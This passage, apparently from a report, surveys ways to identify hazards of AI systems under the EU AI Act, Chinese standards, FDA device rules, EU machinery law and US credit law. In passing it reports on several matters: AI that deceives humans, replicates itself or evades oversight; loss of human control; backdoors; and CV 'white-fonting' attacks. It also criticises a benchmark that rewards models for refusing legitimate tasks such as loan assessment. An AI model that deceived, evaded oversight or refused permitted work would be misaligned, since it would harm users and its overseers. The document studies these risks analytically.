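**Stopping the system.** Article 14(4)(e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is easier to picture for a robot arm than for the ranking tool. Suppose a recruiter notices a fault and stops the tool after it has scored 180 of 400 applicants. Some of the 180 may already have received rejections, and the other 220 may miss the deadline if nobody has time to read their applications. Punzi and colleagues ask what happens to the cases that a system processed before someone halted it. Stopping the tool can therefore create a hazard, which an assessor would miss by considering only what happens without a stop button.

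### Questions instead of a list

Punzi and colleagues turned the same articles into questions for the provider's own staff. Researchers in Pisa worked with the AI developers and compliance staff of a bank to write 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions on Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which sets out what technical documentation must contain. Each item has between 1 and 22 questions.

Questions can be far more specific than the entries in a list of risk sources. For example, Schnitzer and colleagues' list includes "Insufficiently representative data", while the toolkit has questions about whether the test data reflect the expected applicants for each job and whether the sample is still large enough after it is divided into groups. The list also includes "Adversarial input". The toolkit's corresponding question is about "white-fonting", in which applicants hide white text that software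 reads but recruiters do not see, which harms honest applicants by pushing them down the ranking.

The questions also indicate what evidence would answer them. One question is what the provider assumes about which features of a candidate predict job performance. Developers could answer it by removing one item at a time from a CV, such as a career gap, and recording how the score changes. An assessor could use the same test to check whether a suspected hazard is real.

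Almost all of this detail comes from the team's knowledge of recruitment and language models. The Act mentions neither white letters nor career gaps. Where the team stayed closest to the law, its questions are about as open as the provisions. The toolkit's question for Article 9(5) is "Which hazards are present in your specific application?", with no examples. Another entry under Article 9 is more specific and lists some dangers of relying on another company's model, including updates that the provider does not control.

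The toolkit's stated aim is to show that the system satisfies every checklist item. This gives developers a reason to answer reassuringly, which is unhelpful for finding hazards. An assessor might learn more by asking the questions before the design is fixed and treating every "we don't know" as a possible hazard. The toolkit also needs updating, because 24 of its questions are based on the deleted Article 10(5).

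Some providers may lack the information to answer some questions. The provider of a general-purpose model has to give the authorities fuller documentation than it gives firms that build on the model. Under Article 25(4), the two companies are to agree in writing on what information the system provider needs, but Punzi and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office has not yet published the voluntary model terms for such agreements. A small provider of ranking tools may therefore identify a hazard from the law but be unable to judge how serious it is.

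Punzi and colleagues start from the law, but they build on earlier work that started from research papers. In *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) extracted 16 recommended practices from 17 papers on responsible AI. Standards experts compared these with eight international standards and added six more practices. The researchers then read the draft AI Act and matched each of the 22 guidelines to the most relevant articles. The law therefore served as a later check and played no part in generating the guidelines, although the researchers describe them as grounded in regulation.

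Because the method started from research, it produced some entries that the high-risk requirements were unlikely to suggest. These include guidelines to carry out an environmental assessment of the system and to have a diverse team. The closest match for both in the draft Act was Article 69, on voluntary codes of conduct. However, the method could miss a danger that appears in the Act but in none of the papers or standards.

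Each guideline comes with two questions: whether the team has already followed it and, if not, whether it should do so later. Because these questions track countermeasures, someone using them on the ranking tool would learn whether the provider had reported its accuracy for different groups, but would get little help in thinking of hazards involving career gaps or half-finished rankings. Only one of the 22 guidelines is directly about identifying harms and risks, and the team must still do most of the thinking itself.

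Constantinides and colleagues tested the guidelines with 14 AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company, who also used Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist for comparison. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the guidelines averaged 66 and the checklist 44. Twelve of the 14 participants found the guidelines valuable for raising awareness and learning about responsible AI. But in an earlier round of interviews, when there were 22 guidelines, one practitioner had called "the sheer number of the guidelines" the main difficulty. The recruitment toolkit has 488 questions, which would take about 81 hours at ten minutes each.

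Ease of use matters because a team that abandons an assessment halfway will miss the hazards in the rest of it, but the usability study did not measure whether teams found more hazards. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested their toolkit with users. They developed it without job applicants or civil society groups, whom they hope to include in later work.

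## Risk lists, taxonomies and vocabularies built from legal texts

Inverting the AI Act's requirements to identify hazards is slow, and two teams may get different results. An assessor can skip some of this work by using an existing list. Regulators in China and the EU have published lists of risks, and researchers have combined many legal texts into taxonomies, test questions and machine-readable vocabularies. All of these are easier to use than a statute, but each omits part of the law.

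### China's 31 risks

In February 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards named 31 risks that providers of generative AI services must look for in their training data and their models' output. The appendix to TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sorts them into five groups:

- 8 on content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, and false and harmful information
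- 9 on discriminatory content, including discrimination by gender, age, occupation and health
- 5 on commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- 7 on violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- 2 on inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services, such as medical information

Four of the 31 items are catch-alls, such as "other types of discriminatory content". The list also partly restates older law. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compared an earlier draft with China's rules on online content and found that the draft mostly matched them but left out some prohibitions.

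The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) based on the 2024 document, has been in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps all 31 risks in the same five groups, but the appendix that lists them is now only "for reference" rather than "normative", meaning part of the requirements. This change has limited effect because the main text still relies on the list. Providers must ensure that at least 90% of sampled output contains none of the 31 risks. They also must not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The standard defines such content mainly through 29 of the 31 risks.

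The deletions from the main text matter more for finding hazards. The 2024 version told providers to watch for AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. None of these dangers was among the 31 risks, and the new standard omits the paragraph that listed them. It also drops clauses on the supply of chips and on building only on models registered with the authorities. It adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden ways of making a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on users' own devices. Officials may be addressing the deleted dangers elsewhere, but an assessor who uses only the current standard will not find them.

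The standard's guidance bases a test on the list, with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 50 must cover each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 must cover each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider decides how to distribute the rest. The 90% pass mark is an overall rate, so a model could pass despite failing every question on a particular risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 on trade secrets, a model could fail all 20 and lose one percentage point. If the bank has only the minimum 20 questions on each of the five commercial risks, a model could fail all 100 and still score 95%.

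The guidance also calls for at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects such as Chinese history, gender and health. This is sensible, because a model that avoids every sensitive subject also creates a hazard.

The list would help little with the ranking tool. It covers services that generate content for the public, and its entries on discrimination concern the content itself. If the tool gave an applicant 43 out of 100 because of a disability, that score would contain no discriminatory words.

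### The EU's named risks and its search for others

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would affect about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

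The code combines a fixed list with an open search, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains. The fixed list has four "specified" systemic risks, which every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For the open search, the provider takes these steps:

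1. Compile a list of other risks that the model could pose, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider draws on general sources, such as research literature, and on what it knows about this model and similar ones, including incidents.
2. Analyse each candidate's nature, such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and its sources, such as the model's capabilities and tendencies.
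3. Decide which candidates are systemic risks of this model.

The provider then writes scenarios for every risk, both those specified in the code and those found in its own search. It must complete a full assessment at least before the model goes on the EU market. Signatories to the code are also asked to project current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, so the search depends less on past accidents than most legislation does.

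Article 9 gives the provider of the ranking tool no comparable procedure, but that provider could borrow most of this one. It would have to leave out the filter in the third step. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which Emergo by UL quotes, covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model provider could argue that a danger is not systemic if a much weaker model would treat disabled applicants just as unfairly, even though "fundamental rights" is one of the five types it started from.

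The four named risks will probably get more attention than the search, because authorities can check them more easily. The list also needs updating. The chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases.

### AIR 2024: 24 documents in one taxonomy

A group of mostly American researchers tried to record every risk mentioned in a set of government and company documents, whereas regulators choose which risks to list. Their paper, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), covers eight government documents, which are the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation (GDPR), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese texts, including TC260's requirements. The 16 company documents come from nine AI developers and are mostly policies on what customers may not do with a model.

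The researchers read every line themselves instead of using language models, which might have invented risks. They then grouped similar passages into specific risks, and those risks into broader categories. For example, OpenAI's policy restricted tailored legal, medical and financial advice, while Google's policy for its Gemma models banned unlicensed professional practice and also mentioned accounting. The researchers treated legal, medical and financial advice as shared risks and accounting as a separate one. All of these belong to "advice in heavily regulated industries", which falls under "operational misuses" and then "system and operational risks".

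The finished taxonomy has 4 categories at the top level, 16 at the second, 45 at the third and 314 at the fourth. For discrimination, the researchers combined 20 protected characteristics with each kind of discriminatory activity, which gave 60 fourth-level categories. The same method gave 72 for privacy, so these two subjects account for 132 of the 314. Listing every combination raises the count, but it can remind an assessor of characteristics they might otherwise miss, such as pregnancy or genetic information.

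### How much of EU law is binding

The researchers found that only 7 of the 45 third-level categories underlie binding requirements in the AI Act. They found 23 in EU law when they also counted risks from the GDPR and from recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims without imposing duties. An assessor who skips the recitals could therefore miss many of the dangers that legislators had in mind, though the comparison does not show how many of the additional categories came from recitals alone.

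These categories mostly describe harmful uses and outputs, whereas the 40 risk sources that Schnitzer and colleagues derived from the Act are mostly flaws in data, oversight or technology. For example, "Insufficiently representative data" may be a cause of "Discriminatory activities". The Act's articles may therefore still be useful to an assessor, despite the low figure of seven.

The paper's category counts are unreliable. Its text gives 16 categories for the US executive order, but a figure caption gives 20. It gives the number of categories shared by the EU, the US and China as seven, but lists ten. *AIR-BENCH 2024*, a companion paper by the same group (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), gives 11 categories for prohibited and high-risk uses under the AI Act, where the first paper gives seven. The description of the method includes no measure of agreement between coders. The taxonomy can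 still suggest hazards, but its counts are weak evidence of how much a law covers.

Some of AIR 2024's classifications are also doubtful. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm. AIR 2024 puts this ban under "Hate/Toxicity", in the category "Perpetuating harmful beliefs". But a chatbot can push ruinous loans on people in debt while being polite, and someone who looked only at the category name would search for insults and miss this manipulation.

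### Worker harms and documents that have changed

The most useful finding for hazard identification was that the US executive order covered harms to workers that the researchers found in none of the company policies. The order said that AI should not undermine workers' rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause harmful disruption to the labour force. A team that took its list of hazards from the company policies would have missed all of these.

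A use policy is an odd place to look for harms to workers, though, because companies write these policies to control what customers do, and customers include employers who might want to monitor their staff. The gap may reflect commercial interest as much as ignorance. The paper also overstates the force of the order's language when it calls these harms "prohibited", because that language was a statement of principle.

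In other areas, company policies covered risks before the law did. Stability AI's was the only policy that specifically covered non-consensual nudity, and the EU banned AI systems from producing it two years later. Together, the company policies covered more kinds of risk than the government documents did, so an assessor who wants early warning of hazards should read both.

At least three of the eight government documents have changed since 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, the new Chinese standard has replaced TC260's 2024 document, and the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Companies change their policies even more often. The researchers had already coded two versions of OpenAI's policy, and the later one no longer mentioned military uses.

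AIR 2024 is therefore a record of what governments and companies wrote in 2024, so it is unreliable as a guide to current law. It stays useful for longer as a source of hazards, because constant surveillance is just as harmful to workers now that the order is no longer in force. But some entries may not describe harms to people, because a government can put its own interests on a list of risks. The researchers describe Chinese efforts to make companies avoid categories such as "subverting state power" as censorship. An assessor has to decide whether such an entry describes a harm to people or only a legal risk to the company.

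### Turning categories into test prompts

Zeng and colleagues used the 314 categories to build AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts for testing language models. Language models drafted requests, and people edited them until each category had 5 to 10 good ones. The team then used a model to rewrite the requests in uncommon dialects and to add false claims of authority, such as an endorsement by experts, and people checked these versions too.

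One prompt in the finance category places the model in a bank and has it decide whether a customer is eligible for a $50,000 loan. The customer has a credit score of 720, an income of $75,000 and debt payments equal to 30% of income.

A second model, GPT-4o, graded the answers using separate instructions for each category. It gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for real help with the task, even if the answer included an ethical warning. Its grades agreed well with human raters' grades (kappa of 0.86). Among 22 models available in 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet refused most often, at 89%, and DBRX Instruct least often, at 15%.

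AIR-Bench showed that earlier tests had missed subjects found in the law. Of the three tests the team examined, the most extensive covered 32 of the 45 third-level categories, and none covered automated decision-making. But under AIR-Bench's scoring, a model that assesses a loan application fails, however accurate and fair its decision is. Refusal is not always the right answer, because the AI Act allows companies to sell systems that assess creditworthiness if they meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

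The same problem arises with the ranking tool. The benchmark attaches invented CVs to some prompts, supposedly to see whether the model adds adequate warnings, yet its general scoring rule gives no credit for a warning. A tool that refused to rank anyone would score perfectly and be useless, while one that ranked applicants would fail whether or not it marked down people with career gaps. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they test the model as if it were the whole system, without the human oversight that might surround it. Their conclusion that no model fully aligned with the Act's risk categories is therefore about refusals and does not show that any system would break the law.

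Later work has relied less on refusals. COMPL-AI, published by Guldimann and colleagues in October 2024, starts from the AI Act's broad principles and matches them with existing tests of properties such as robustness and fairness. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi and colleagues started from existing benchmarks instead, sorting nearly 195,000 public questions by the model capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators. They found no questions on evading human oversight or on self-replication, although loss of control is one of the code's four specified risks. The legal categories helped the researchers find this gap in testing, which is a better use for them than setting a pass mark.

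### AIRO and VAIR: a record for each risk

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two linked vocabularies that let an assessor record how a particular system could cause a harm such as discrimination, rather than only name the harm. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines 56 general concepts and the relations between them in a form that software can process. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms under these concepts.

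AIRO separates the causes of a risk from two kinds of outcome. For the ranking tool, an entry could run like this:

1. **Risk source:** the hiring data includes very few people with disabilities.
2. **Risk:** the tool may underrate able applicants with disabilities.
3. **Consequence:** the employer's shortlist leaves out good candidates.
4. **Impact:** an applicant loses a chance of work through discrimination.

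In AIRO, a hazard is one type of risk source. This differs from the usage in earlier sections, where the low scores themselves would be the hazard.

Separating consequence from impact corrects a bias in international risk standards, which define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. An employer following such a standard could record an unfilled vacancy but not the effect on the applicant. A separate field for impact makes that omission obvious. Users can also attach a countermeasure to any link in the chain, such as better data to the first or a complaints route to the last.

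The researchers filled in a record for Proctify, an invented but realistic system that watches students through a webcam during online exams. These are some of its entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Education |
| Purpose | Detecting prohibited behaviour during a test |
| Capability | Facial recognition |
| Deployer | A university |
| User | An instructor |
| People subject to the system | The student; anyone else in the room |
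| Output | An alarm about suspicious behaviour |
| Risk | Inaccuracy for people with darker skin |
| Countermeasure | Testing for bias |

The field for people subject to the system helps assessors find hazards. Without having to fill it in, an assessor might not think of a student's flatmate, who never agreed to appear on camera. For the ranking tool, the same field might prompt the assessor to consider the referees whose names and phone numbers appear in CVs.

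The other two records describe real systems: Uber's facial recognition checks on drivers, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to predict whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. When Uber's system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver could lose both their contract and their licence. Critics had already documented the harms in both cases, so the records show that the vocabulary can describe known hazards, but not whether it helps anyone find new ones.

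VAIR has 118 terms for the purposes of AI systems and 44 for risk sources, but only 4 for consequences and 5 for impacts. Annex III of the AI Act has a similar imbalance. Golpayegani and colleagues did not aim for a complete list, and users can add terms, but an assessor who relied on the ready-made terms would get more help describing a system than identifying whom it could harm.

### Keeping up with seven versions of the Act

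Work on the vocabularies began in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The researchers followed it through seven versions, ending with the final text of July 2024. They split their original single ontology in two because the general concepts hardly changed between drafts, but the specific terms kept changing. AIRO holds the general concepts, and the specific terms are in VAIR, which can grow or change without affecting AIRO. Each definition taken from a law or standard links to its source, so a user can check whether that source has changed.

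When legislators removed some uses from the high-risk list, the researchers kept the corresponding purposes in VAIR. Keeping them is useful for hazard identification, because a use that worried someone during the negotiations may still be dangerous. But it would mislead a user who assumed that every purpose in VAIR is high-risk under the current Act. The paper mentions the amendment of July 2026 but does not describe revising VAIR to match it.

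Other researchers have reused AIRO, the framework, more than VAIR, the list of terms. Golpayegani and colleagues examined publications that cited their earlier papers and found that 22 of the 63 citing AIRO reused it, compared with 8 of the 58 citing VAIR. Those who have built on AIRO include researchers at IBM, which suggests that it is practical outside universities.

### Choosing a form

The table compares what each form offers an assessor of the ranking tool.

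| Form | What it is good for | What it offers for the ranking tool | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 31 risks | Checking generated content | Types of discriminatory content | Unfair scores without offensive words |
| EU Code of Practice | Searching beyond a fixed list | "Fundamental rights" as a place to start | Risks that are not "systemic" |
| AIR 2024 | Comparing many documents | Automated decisions; discrimination by disability | Who has to act, and under what conditions |
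| AIR-Bench | Comparing models quickly | Prompts with invented CVs | The difference between a ban and a conditional permission |
| AIRO and VAIR | Storing and searching risk records | Fields for causes, outcomes and people affected | The judgement behind a legal conclusion |

Proctify's record includes a line declaring that the system complies with the GDPR. Software can quickly find and copy that line, but a lawyer might need weeks to decide whether it is true. Terms such as "sufficiently representative" cause the same difficulty, because a record can show that a provider tested for bias without showing that the testing was enough.

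A small provider could combine these tools cheaply by going through AIR 2024's 45 third-level categories for possible hazards, following the code's first two steps to look for more, and recording the results in AIRO's fields. It should also record the wording of the provision and the date of the version it used for each entry taken from a law, so that when the law changes, it can correct the legal reference without deleting the hazard.

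## Hazards named in rules for medical devices, machinery and credit

General lists of AI risks are broad because they have to cover systems as different as chatbots and hospital scanners. Regulators of a single sector can be more specific. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the risks it identifies in each new type of medical device and what manufacturers must do about them. EU machinery law covers dangers such as crushing and unexpected movement, and US credit law covers credit refusals that nobody can explain. An assessor in one of these sectors can take much of a first list of hazards from the rules, though each set of rules has gaps in its coverage of AI.

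### How FDA creates a list for a new device

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, with the strictest controls in class III. A device unlike anything on the market starts in class III automatically, but its maker can ask FDA for a lower class through the De Novo procedure. If FDA agrees, it defines a new device type, identifies the risks to health and sets "special controls", which are conditions for every device of that type. Later manufacturers can reach the market by showing that their product is equivalent and meets the same controls.

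FDA did this in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at a doctor's surgery photograph the patient's retinas, and the software determines, without an eye specialist, whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs a referral. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* calls the new type a "retinal diagnostic software device". The controls for this type are in section 886.1100 of the federal medical device regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR.

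The risks for this type come down to three. The table sets them beside the controls that do most to address them.

| Risk to health | Main controls |
|---|---|
| The software misses the disease, and treatment comes late | Clinical testing; analysis of software hazards; a warning that patients still need follow-up care |
| The software reports disease that is not there, and the patient has unnecessary procedures | Clinical testing; analysis of software hazards |
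| The operator takes photographs that are too poor to use | A training programme; tests of whether the training works; instructions on image quality |

**Missed disease.** In the trial that supported IDx-DR, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 90% of those without it. At that detection rate, it would miss about 26 of every 200 patients with the disease. Those patients may wait a year for their next screening while the disease gets worse.

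**False alarms.** At the same clinic, the software would refer 80 people who do not have the disease. Each of them loses time and may worry, but a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight. A single accuracy figure would count both errors equally. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to test sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) separately. They must also report how often a positive or negative result is right.

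A nurse who has never used a retinal camera may take blurred pictures, and the software may then give a wrong result or none. The FDA requires a training programme and a test of how the training affects users' performance. These requirements are more concrete than the AI Act's rule that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These entries are more complete than most of those an assessor can draw from the AI Act, because they link a failure to an injury. An assessor who read only the three risks would miss several hazards that appear only in the controls. Manufacturers must plan for cyberattacks, describe how camera hardware affects performance, and specify which technical changes could make the device less safe. They must also warn users not to rely on the device for diseases outside its approved use. Otherwise, a patient who gets a negative result might skip the examination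 where a doctor would have found glaucoma.

The regulation is weaker on unequal performance. Manufacturers must describe the patients in their clinical tests, but no control expressly requires separate results for each ethnic group. FDA's public summary of IDx-DR also omits how the company established the correct labels for its training data. Inaccurate labels are among the 40 risk sources that Schnitzer and colleagues derived from the AI Act, and Article 10 of the Act is largely about such problems. FDA concentrates on whether the finished device works in patients. A good trial can expose bad data only if it includes enough of the patients for whom the bad data make the device less accurate.

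### Newer devices, and a list that arrives late

An order FDA published in 2026 covers software that uses machine learning to take measurements from radiological images. FDA defines this type of software partly by its "predetermined change control plan", under which a manufacturer describes planned modifications and may then make them within agreed limits. The order also has a table of risks and mitigation measures.

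The definition itself suggests that updates can be a hazard. An update could improve average accuracy but make measurements worse for patients with unusual anatomy, and doctors who had learned to trust the earlier version might not notice. An assessor can therefore ask which patients might do worse after each planned change.

The order took effect on 17 June 2026, but the classification had applied since 24 February 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026). So for more than three years, the codified regulations had no entry for this type of device. FDA's individual De Novo decisions are therefore a better place to look for recent devices.

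One such decision, from May 2025, concerns Clairity Allix5, which estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer within five years. The classification, which the software consultancy Innolitics reproduces, excludes using the software to detect cancer, to recommend care or as the only basis for a clinical decision. Each exclusion points to a foreseeable misuse. For instance, a doctor in a hurry might treat a low five-year risk as evidence that today's mammogram is clear.

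In June 2025, FDA also published *Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System*, which sets out a class for systems that guide staff in acquiring images. Such guidance could reduce the problem of poor photographs that FDA identified for IDx-DR, but an inexperienced operator could also accept a bad image because the software approved it. A system that controls a hazard in one device can therefore create hazards of its own.

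FDA also revises its earlier judgements. In March 2026, it moved optical devices for detecting melanoma and devices that measure the skin's electrical impedance from class III to class II with special controls (FDA, 2026). The lower class means that FDA considers those controls sufficient, not that missed melanomas have become less dangerous.

### ISO 14971 and the hazards FDA did not list

One of the controls in section 886.1100 requires software documentation based on "a comprehensive hazard analysis", so checking FDA's own list of hazards is not enough. Manufacturers usually look for other hazards using ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard is voluntary in the US, but FDA recognises it and manufacturers use it worldwide.

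A manufacturer following the standard does roughly this:

1. Describe the intended use and the misuse that it can reasonably foresee.
2. List the characteristics of the device that could affect safety, such as its dependence on a particular camera.
3. Identify known and foreseeable hazards, both when the device works normally and when something fails.
4. For each hazard, work out the sequences of events that could expose someone to it.

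The manufacturer then estimates and controls the risks, checks whether the controls create new ones, and collects information after the device goes on sale. The manufacturer considers misuse in the first step, unlike under Article 9 of the AI Act.

The fourth step adds most to FDA's list. Suppose a clinic replaces its camera with a model that renders colours slightly differently. The software reads early bleeding as healthy tissue, the nurse tells the patient to return in a year, and the patient loses some sight in the meantime. The term "false negative" describes only the software's misreading, whereas the full sequence shows where the manufacturer could have intervened, for instance by making the software reject images from an untested camera.

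Harm can also follow a correct result. If the software detects disease but nobody books the referral, the patient is no better off than after a false negative. FDA's warning about follow-up care relates to this hazard, but a manufacturer that tested only the software's accuracy would miss it. The standard requires the assessment to consider what happens in normal use, which includes how referrals are booked.

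ISO 14971 defines harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment, which leaves out fundamental rights. A manufacturer selling the same eye software in the EU will have to consider those rights as well, because medical devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Article 9(10) lets manufacturers combine the two risk assessments. Under Article 2(13), added by the 2026 amendment, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements may be limited where product law already protects people equally well. Until then, a combined assessment needs additional entries for hazards such as leaks of patients' retinal images, which can hurt people without injuring them physically.

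### Machinery: essential requirements and a checklist

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the EU's current machinery directive from 20 January 2027. Annex III of the Regulation contains essential health and safety requirements, which specify what a machine must achieve and mostly let the manufacturer choose the technical solution. They cover control systems and stopping, as well as moving parts, noise and many other sources of injury.

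The manufacturer must first assess a machine's risks to find out which of the annex's requirements apply to it. Hazard lists help with this assessment. ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, has an annex of example hazards. The 2010 edition groups them by type, including mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, material and ergonomic hazards. For each type, it gives origins, such as a moving part, and possible consequences, such as crushing.

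A factory robot arm might use a camera and a trained model to slow down when a person comes near. The manufacturer first sets the machine's limits: what the arm is for, how far it reaches and how long its parts last. It then lists the tasks people perform in each phase of the arm's life, from transport and installation to use, cleaning, repair and scrapping. For every task, it checks for each type of hazard. Finally, it applies the relevant essential requirements and reduces the risks, preferring safer design, then guards, then warnings.

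Crossing tasks with hazard types reveals hazards that neither list would reveal alone. For example, to clean the camera, a worker has to stand within the arm's reach while the arm cannot detect her. An assessor who thought only about production would probably miss this, because the camera is working during production.

The checklist in ISO 12100 reflects a long history of workplace injuries. A press can crush a hand whether or not an AI model controls it, but the model changes the reasons why the press might close. The standard's examples cover physical dangers very well but offer much less on causes such as a model failing to recognise a person in a wheelchair. The manufacturer of a robot arm has to add such causes from its knowledge of the model.

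### Machines whose behaviour evolves

The Machinery Regulation has a rule for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise later as the machine evolves, if the manufacturer intended that evolution and could foresee it when it sold the machine.

Annex III also says that control systems of this kind must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must allow people to correct the machine at all times, and manufacturers must enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions. Other provisions cover psychological stress from working near machines and require autonomous machines to communicate what they are about to do. Failing to meet these requirements can create hazards, such as a robot arm that learns a faster path through a walkway or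 one whose next movement a nearby worker cannot predict.

Annex I of the Regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* treats these systems as the central issue in the new regime. It is uncertain which systems count as self-evolving. A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly does, but this is less clear for a model that is trained once and then frozen, even though its behaviour also came from data.

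The answer matters less for finding hazards than for certification. If a factory changes its uniforms from orange to grey, a frozen model may stop recognising workers against a grey floor. This would put them in more danger even though the model has not evolved. An assessor should look at changes around the machine as well as in its software.

### What the July 2026 amendment did

The AI Act originally listed machinery law in Section A of Annex I, so manufacturers of high-risk AI machinery would have had to meet the Act's requirements directly. In July 2026, legislators moved machinery law to Section B, so Article 9 and the other high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to such machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* states that, as a result, a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

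The Commission must reintroduce the requirements through the Machinery Regulation, by adding health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, a manufacturer can gain a presumption of conformity by following the relevant AI Act standards that the Commission has cited.

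Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm writing before the amendment passed, advised manufacturers not to wait, because they must assess risks using current technical standards even where no harmonised standards exist. To avoid liability, the firm added, they should also consider the state of science and technology. A hazard described in research but missing from ISO 12100 may therefore still belong in the risk assessment.

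It is unclear how much of the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights will remain after the move. The European Union's amendment calls for protection consistent with the Act, but the Commission's power is to add "health and safety requirements". The robot arm's camera might also record how often each worker takes a break. This would not be an injury in the sense of ISO 12100, so a manufacturer using only machinery rules could overlook it.

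The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which is now one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that optimises the arm's speed has no safety function, but its failure might still make the arm hit someone. The manufacturer should therefore examine what happens when each component fails before deciding that it is only there for efficiency.

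### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, give credit applicants protections from which an assessor can infer hazards. Credit rules rarely list hazards directly.

A creditor that refuses an application has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to get them. Section 1002.9(b), quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, requires the reasons to be the principal ones. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach the required score is not enough. The obvious hazard is a refusal that nobody can explain. An applicant whose file contains another person's debt cannot correct the mistake if the bank tells her only that her score was 580.

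Another hazard is an explanation that sounds specific but is wrong. Regulation B includes a sample form, reproduced on CustomsMobile, that lists reasons such as an incomplete application or too few credit references. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant because its model gave heavy weight to where he shops, and the bank ticks the nearest reason on the form, his length of employment. He may stay in his job for another two years to improve his chances, even though this won't help.

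The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, addressed this problem in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024). It told creditors using AI that they could not rely on the sample reasons unless those were the actual reasons. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the agency withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025. It withdrew them along with dozens of other documents and did not dispute their content in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it is in the regulation itself.

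Complex models make the duty hard to meet. With a simple scorecard, a bank can see how many points an applicant lost on each item, such as 40 for high card balances, 25 for a short credit history and 5 for recent enquiries. The largest losses are the principal reasons. But a machine-learning model might deduct 30 points when an applicant has both a short credit history and a recent house move, and nothing for either alone. There is no unique way to divide those 30 points between the two. Two reasonable methods of explanation can therefore give different principal reasons for the same applicant, and an assessor should check how often that happens.

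### Proxies, and the end of the effects test

ECOA prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has used certain consumer rights. As with CVs, removing these traits from the data leaves proxies for them, such as postcodes. A model can learn to use these proxies by itself, since its training rewards whatever predicts repayment.

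Until this year, Regulation B also addressed a wider hazard called disparate impact, in which a neutral rule hurts one group more than others without a good reason. The regulation called its test for this the "effects test", and its official commentary expressly applied the test to neutral factors in credit scoring. The test came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection with the work.

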